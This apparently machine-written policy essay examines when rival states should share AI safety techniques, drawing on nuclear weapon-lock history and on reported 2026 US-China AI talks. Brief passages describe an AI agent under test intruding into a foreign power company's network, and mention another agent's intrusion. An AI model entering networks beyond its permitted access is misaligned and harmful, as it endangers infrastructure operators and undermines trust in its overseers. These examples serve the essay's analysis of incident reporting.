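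Ding's Pakistani case begins with the country's nuclear tests in 1998 and ends in 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might steal a Pakistani weapon. The United States, which had by then waived its sanctions, helped with training, fences and detection equipment, but not with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it difficult to help with the weapons themselves. Pakistani officers also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal, and the two countries' weapons scientists lacked the long experience of working together that might have reassured them.

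The United States shared far more with Russia between 1994 and 2007. American and Russian weapons laboratories had started joint projects soon after the Soviet collapse, and a December 1994 agreement let them exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Meeting repeatedly over many years let the scientists learn what the other side needed and how to discuss a device without revealing how to defeat it.

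Ding concludes that the difficulty of sharing a safety technology depends heavily on how complex it is. A state can pass on a simple device by describing it. A complex one involves practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so sharing it requires regular contact between engineers on both sides and enough trust for them to speak usefully. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the history of PALs to AI, also finds that the lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan.

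Four cases in which the same state gave the help cannot prove this. Regular contact may result from good political relations, and Russia in the 1990s was short of money and much less hostile than the Soviet Union had been. The Soviet case best separates the two explanations, because McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Bad relations alone therefore do not prevent a state from sharing a simple device.

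If Ding is right, engineers should start meeting before their governments have anything sensitive to discuss. Such contact is easy to lose. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

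### Reasons to withhold a safety device

Ding reviews several objections to sharing, including that help can signal approval. If the United States had given Pakistan PALs soon after its tests, other governments might have concluded that building a bomb was a way to get American assistance. This objection is weaker for AI because no treaty forbids states from training frontier models, but it still applies to some uses. An American institute that helped a Chinese police contractor make its face recognition more reliable would reduce mistaken arrests but would also help with mass surveillance.

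A safety device can also encourage its owner to take more risks. According to a RAND commentary, American policymakers feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The commentary describes a similar danger in AI, where an army might connect a slightly more reliable model to weapons it would not have trusted the old model to control.

A simple calculation shows when increased use would cancel the benefit of safety help. Suppose a rival's AI programme has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do 500 units of harm to the giver, an expected harm of 10 units a year. If safety help cuts the chance of an accident by a quarter, the expected harm falls to 7.5. But if the rival responds by using its systems 50% more, and the risk rises in proportion, the expected harm becomes 11.25 and the giver is worse off. The break-even point is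 an increase in use of one third. The less the help improves safety, the smaller the increase in use that would make it do net harm.

Another objection is that sharing exposes the giver's own weaknesses. An engineer who studies an American lock begins to learn how to defeat one. Likewise, a laboratory that explains exactly how its filters detect a cyberattack also helps attackers get past them. The giver can reduce this risk by sharing a general principle or an older design, though the recipient then gets less protection.

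Recipients have the opposite worry, that the technology they are given could secretly be used against them. Pakistan feared this about nuclear weapon locks, and Chinese officials have raised it about chips. A government can partly address this worry by publishing a safety tool in full, which lets foreign engineers look for back doors. When the American standards agency NIST needed a new encryption method in the late 1990s, it held an open international competition and chose a Belgian design that anyone could examine.

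### How much each kind of help would give away

RAND considers some AI safety topics much riskier to share with China than others. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers can use RLHF to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a Chinese developer could also use it to teach a model Communist Party doctrine.

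RLHF also makes models more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A country short of chips would value such an improvement highly. But RLHF is now public and Chinese developers use it, so an American who explained the basic method today would give away almost nothing. How much sharing a technique gives away depends on whether it is still secret as well as on what it can do.

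Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its answers, is harder to judge. Its main purpose is to provide evidence that a system is safe, but RAND notes that a few discoveries have also inspired more efficient model designs, which are most valuable to developers who cannot buy enough advanced hardware.

An evaluation consists of a procedure and a set of tasks. The procedure includes how many attempts the model gets and whether the testers turn off its safeguards. Explaining these choices would help a Chinese institute run better tests without making any model more capable. The tasks are more sensitive to share. RAND warns that a developer could use an evaluation of cyberattack skills to train a model in those skills.

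*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research between rivals would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable subjects. Rival governments have a practical reason to develop verification tools together, since neither is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone.

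The security of model weights is a different problem, because Washington has reasons both to help Chinese laboratories and to hold back. If criminals stole a powerful model from a careless Chinese laboratory, Americans could be among the victims. But American intelligence agencies may want to obtain the same weights, and detailed advice could show how American laboratories defend their own. General advice is already available in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a longer RAND study that describes 38 ways to attack an AI developer and sets out five levels of protection. Advice on protecting weights doesn't help with the many Chinese models whose developers publish them.

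The table also includes Ding's finding about contact between engineers. The ratings for incident reporting, risk frameworks, evaluation tasks and alignment techniques are based on RAND's commentary, and the rating for verification tools is based on Bucknall and colleagues. The other ratings and the whole last column are inferences.

| Topic | What the rival would gain | Capability passed on | Contact between engineers |
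|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warning of failures and their causes | Low, if reports omit attack methods | Little |
| Risk frameworks and danger thresholds | Procedures for deciding when to stop | Low, though they may encourage wider use | Little |
| Evaluation procedures | More reliable tests | Low | Some |
| Evaluation tasks for cyberattacks | Tests that can double as training material | High | Little |
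| Verification tools | Ways to check a declaration without seeing the model | Low, if the tools protect each side's secrets | Regular |
| Security of weights | Protection against theft | Low, but details could expose the giver's defences | Some for general advice; regular for a particular site |
| Alignment techniques | Models that follow their developers' wishes more reliably | High for unpublished methods; low for public ones | Regular for unpublished methods |

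Incident reporting is the easiest place to begin, because it gives away little and does not require a long relationship. The United States might also learn from China. RAND points out that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that their American counterparts lacked.

Critics of secrecy argue that Chinese researchers will find most of the same techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the top laboratories became much faster. That is a good reason to protect a new training method, but it hardly justifies withholding a reporting form from a rival.

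### What American and Chinese officials have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology companies. No second round took place before President Biden left office.

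Biden and President Xi Jinping did agree, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The promise was clear about which decision it covered, but it required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine and neither gained a way to check the other's compliance.

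Talks resumed under President Trump in September 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue of the new series, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Bessent wanted the two governments to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Trade negotiators can agree on such a list, but Ding considers regular contact between engineers necessary for complex technology.

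Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to hold a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

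The announcements left the incident channel largely undefined. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking who would be at each end and whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents entering sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

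If an American laboratory discovered that an AI agent it was testing had entered a Chinese power company's network, a useful first message would give the time of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used, and whether the laboratory had stopped it. Chinese engineers could check these details against their own records and begin to judge whether the American account was true. The message would not need to include the model or explain the flaw that let the agent in, although the power company would eventually need to know enough to fix the flaw.

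The message would also have to arrive quickly. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion. A channel between governments is of no use until the company has told its own government, so the United States would need a domestic reporting duty.

A Cold War agreement offers a model for defining an incident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The agreement defined the kind of event that triggered this duty, so officials did not have to decide this during a crisis. Notification also depends on the other side answering, however, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon.

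Bessent raised expectations on 10 November 2026 when he said that the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, promised greater cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

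The clearest result was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. It is broader but less precise than the Lima understanding. It is also less firmly established, since no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent gave the public description. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

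No public report appears to confirm that officials held the promised November dialogue or that the two sides exchanged any testing methods. UDN gave the date as 27 November. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### Containment and leakage

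Many in China suspect that American safety proposals are partly a way to hold the country back. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes using technological monopolies and exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. American officials have given some grounds for this suspicion. AsiaOne reports that Bessent, in the same interview where he described the military understanding, said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

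The suspicion is most reasonable when a rule would restrict the follower more than the leader. If the two governments limited all future training runs to the size of the largest American model, American companies would keep what they had and Chinese companies might never catch up. Incident reports and advice on how to run tests do not have this effect. An American negotiator who wanted to be believed would start with such help and keep it separate from any demand about chips.

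Americans fear what Chinese visitors might learn, because the contact that lets engineers build trust also gives them chances to pick up secrets. The accusations of 1999 show how quickly suspicion of espionage can end an exchange. Ding's remedy is therefore hardest to apply between the states that may need it most. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation", as quoted by VOA, is another obstacle, though it affects binding agreements more than voluntary help.

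Scientists have kept some contact going without their governments. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Official contact has also become easier to arrange in one respect. China had no national AI safety body when RAND published its commentary in January 2025, but the next month a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in such discussions.

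Publishing safety tools avoids some of the difficulty. The British government's AI institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, under an open licence in May 2024. A Chinese engineer can download it and check every line for a back door without meeting a British official. The software sets up and scores tests, but users who work alone will have to learn slowly which dangers to test for and how far to trust a reassuring result.

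### Help for states with little capacity

Free help also suits friendly states that could not meet a supplier's demanding conditions. If a government has no qualified testers, threatening its chip supply will not give it a good AI regulator. It needs trained people first, and it can use free tools such as Inspect in the meantime.

Kenya has gained some practical experience through the international network of AI institutes. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested two models with published weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards, and found that the models' safety varied between languages. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its citizens use foreign models, and its government would have learned little from an English-only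 test about how safe those models are for them. The other institutes benefited too, because they needed people who could judge answers in Kiswahili.

Larger programmes mostly help countries use AI. Britain, Canada and other partners announced an £80 million collaboration in November 2023 to support AI for development, mainly in Africa. In September 2024 the US State Department and eight American technology companies promised more than $100 million, largely for access to models, computing and training. China sponsored a United Nations resolution on building AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with American support. China later promised to hold ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025.

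These programmes may improve safety indirectly, since an official who understands how a model works can question its seller more effectively. But they also increase the use of AI, so the calculation about riskier deployment applies to partners as well as rivals. A donor could reduce this risk by spending part of the money on testers and incident reporting in the same country.

None of the donors appears to have measured whether this help has prevented accidents or made a recipient's AI systems safer. They mostly report what they have supplied, such as money and training places, and these figures can be misleading. In 2007 the GAO, the US congressional audit office, found that the Energy Department counted 175 buildings holding nuclear material, most of them in Russia, as "secured", although some had received only limited improvements.

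A donor could measure the effect of training without waiting for an accident. It could plant faults in ten models and count how many a country's inspectors find before and after a course. Suppose they find three before and seven after, while inspectors in a similar country still waiting for the course improve from three to five over the same period, perhaps because the free software has got better. The course then probably accounts for only two of the four extra faults found.
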